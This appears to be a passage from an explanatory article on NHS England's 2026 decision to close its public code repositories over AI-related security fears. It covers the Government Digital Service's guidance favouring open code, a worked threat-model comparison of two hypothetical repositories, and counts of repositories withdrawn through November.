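The Government Digital Service sets standards for the UK government's online services. It heard concerns from technology leaders in the civil service and published its advice three days after NHS England's deadline, according to The Stack's *UK gov tells public sector to keep publishing code*. Its advice, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, mentions reports of organisations closing repositories because of AI, but doesn't name NHS England or Cal.com. Eden (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS’s decision to retreat from Open Source*, interpreted this advice as a "brutal" public rebuke of the NHS, which is unusual between parts of the civil service.

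The Government Digital Service accepts that publishing source code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and speed up an attacker's analysis, and that AI may increase this effect. But it thinks the main danger comes from flaws in running systems and from slow repairs. It bases this view partly on "user research" that it doesn't describe, and it gives no figure for how much source code helps attackers.

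For someone responsible for a repository, the advice amounts to a series of steps:

1. **Start with open code.** The team needs a reason to close the repository and doesn't need one to publish it.
2. **Check that the team can look after the system.** It needs a named owner, a way for outsiders to report flaws, a secure design, automatic scans and agreed deadlines for patches. Passwords, keys and sensitive operational details must stay out of the code.
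3. **If the team falls short, fix that first.** Managers should provide the missing staff or retire the system. Closing the code is not an acceptable substitute.
4. **Write a short threat model for any exception.** The team has to state who the attacker is, what publication would add to what that attacker can already do, and how this could realistically lead to harm.
5. **Keep the exception narrow and temporary.** It should cover only the code that needs it and have a time limit, and someone should review it periodically before renewing it.
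6. **Patch faster in every case.** AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, so teams need to repair flaws quickly whether their code is open or closed.

Departments set their own patch deadlines and decide how long an exception may last. A department that wanted to keep its code private could therefore set a long time limit and renew it repeatedly, unless someone outside the team questioned the threat model.

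The third step is the most debatable. Services whose owners are slow to patch are in the most danger, and secrecy might help them a little, as in the scanner example earlier. Under the guidance, their owners can't close the code even as a stopgap. The Government Digital Service argues, as Saffron did, that teams feel less urgency about fixing flaws in private code. It also warns that closure can become "a one-way door", because private code gradually changes in ways that make it harder to publish again. Both arguments are plausible. But the NHS can't quickly retire a service that patients depend on, and hiring takes time, so the owner of a neglected service has few good options in the meantime.

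The Government Digital Service also warned that other departments could easily copy a broad justification based on AI, and that widespread closure would make it harder for public bodies to share code.

### Two hypothetical repositories

Two invented examples show how the test works. One repository is a library of the buttons, forms and layouts that NHS websites share. The other holds the code for a login service that checks who a patient is before showing their medical record. In both examples, the team already meets the minimum standard.

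| Question | Page-design library | Patient login service |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | Someone who wants to run harmful code in visitors' browsers | A criminal who wants medical records |
| What does publication add? | Very little, because every visitor's browser already receives most of the code | Details of the checks that the server makes |
| What is the path to harm? | A flaw in a shared form could affect many sites, but an attacker can look for it on any of them | An attacker could spot a missing check and sign in as another patient |
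| What should the team do? | Publish the code | Publish most of it, and close a part only if there is a specific danger |

Cal.com's account-takeover flaw in January shows that mistakes in login code can be serious, but the login team can't justify closing its own code just by saying that logins are sensitive. It has to explain what an attacker would gain from reading the code. For example, if the service blocks an account after a certain pattern of suspicious attempts, someone who knew the exact limits could stay just below them. The team could keep those limits in a small private repository, review the decision after six months and publish everything else.

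The decision would be harder if a serious flaw took three weeks to repair. The team might have grounds to close the affected code during that time. But some attackers may already have copies, so in its threat model the team should compare keeping the code public with closing it now, not with never having published it.

Under SDLC-8, both repositories are private unless the Engineering Board agrees otherwise, and the library's team would have to show an exceptional need to publish buttons and forms. This means NHS England doesn't have to sort its repositories before closing them. The government's approach takes more care with sensitive code but requires no special approval for harmless code.

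### How NHS England's position differed from Cal.com's

The commercial motives that critics suspected at Cal.com don't apply to NHS England. It has no investors, doesn't need to turn free users into paying ones, and can't lose patients to a competitor that copies its software. Its decision shows that fear of AI can be enough to make an organisation close its code, which makes Cal.com's stated reason somewhat easier to believe. However, NHS England may also have wanted to save staff time, and its decision doesn't show that either organisation judged the danger correctly.

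Unlike Cal.com, NHS England also had a duty to publish its code. Under the NHS service standard, teams should write new code in the open from the start and let others reuse it, with a few exceptions, such as code that would reveal an unannounced policy. Taxpayers have already paid for the software, and sharing it helps other health organisations avoid paying for the same work again or depending on one supplier. NHS England had more reason to explain itself publicly because patients in England can't leave the NHS as easily as customers could leave Cal.com.

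The two organisations also closed different kinds of code. Cal.com hid the production code of one hosted service that stores customers' data. NHS England's rule covered a large and varied collection of code, much of it unconnected to any live service. Cal.com's closure was therefore better aimed at the threat both described, even if the protection was small. However, a successful attack on one of the NHS's few sensitive services could do far more harm than one on a scheduling company.

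### What happened after May

NHS England had closed nearly 200 repositories by 17 May, according to Eden, though Kimmich and John noted that other estimates at the time went above 850. Some NHS code was still public.

The withdrawals continued after the summer. Näder (2026) wrote for FSFE on 23 November, in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, that there was no sign of a reversal. At least 152 more repositories had disappeared from four NHS-related organisations since the start of September, or about 13 a week. Roughly a third of those organisations' repositories had gone since May. The missing repositories included code for vaccination and screening services, and for analysing health statistics.

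The highest estimate from May is hard to reconcile with that total. If 850 repositories were no more than a third, the original number was at least 2,550, about three times the number on the three main NHS accounts in June 2025. The lower estimate fits better, since nearly 200 by mid-May and 152 since September make about 350, which would be a third of roughly 1,050. This sum leaves out anything withdrawn between those periods, and the counts may not cover the same organisations.

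Näder used a public list of code that UK government bodies have removed. The person who compiles the list also keeps copies of the code. List (2026), in *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)*, looked through this archive in August and found mostly web code, data analysis and odd pieces of server code, which supports Eden's view that much of the material was harmless. The archive also includes repositories from the Met Office, the national weather service, so SDLC-8 can't explain every removal. Public bodies delete or move old projects for ordinary reasons too.

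Näder's figures imply that about two thirds of the repositories were still public six months after the deadline. NHS England may have approved many exemptions, or its teams may be working through the repositories slowly. The number of public repositories has fallen steadily since September, which suggests that slow progress is at least part of the explanation and makes it hard to keep calling the measure temporary.

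Eden had asked for NHS England's internal reasoning under the Freedom of Information Act, which normally gives public bodies 20 working days to reply. His request was still pending in September, and he had not reported an answer by late November. The reply could show whether NHS England assessed the risk of individual repositories and whether anyone there discussed Cal.com.

Public pressure has not changed the policy either. More than 2,000 people had signed a petition against the closure by mid-May. Beedell (2026) started another on Parliament's website, titled *Reverse NHS England's decision to make its code repositories closed-source*. NHS England does not appear to have published a revised version of SDLC-8 or announced that it has reopened any repositories.

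NHS England could ignore the government's advice because nobody made it comply. Kimmich and John point out that the Government Digital Service's standards apply across government, but enforcement is inconsistent and NHS England has considerable independence. Eden suggested giving the Government Digital Service the power to veto decisions like this one. He also hoped that the Department of Health and Social Care would step in. The government plans to merge NHS England into that department, which would then have to decide whether to keep the code private.
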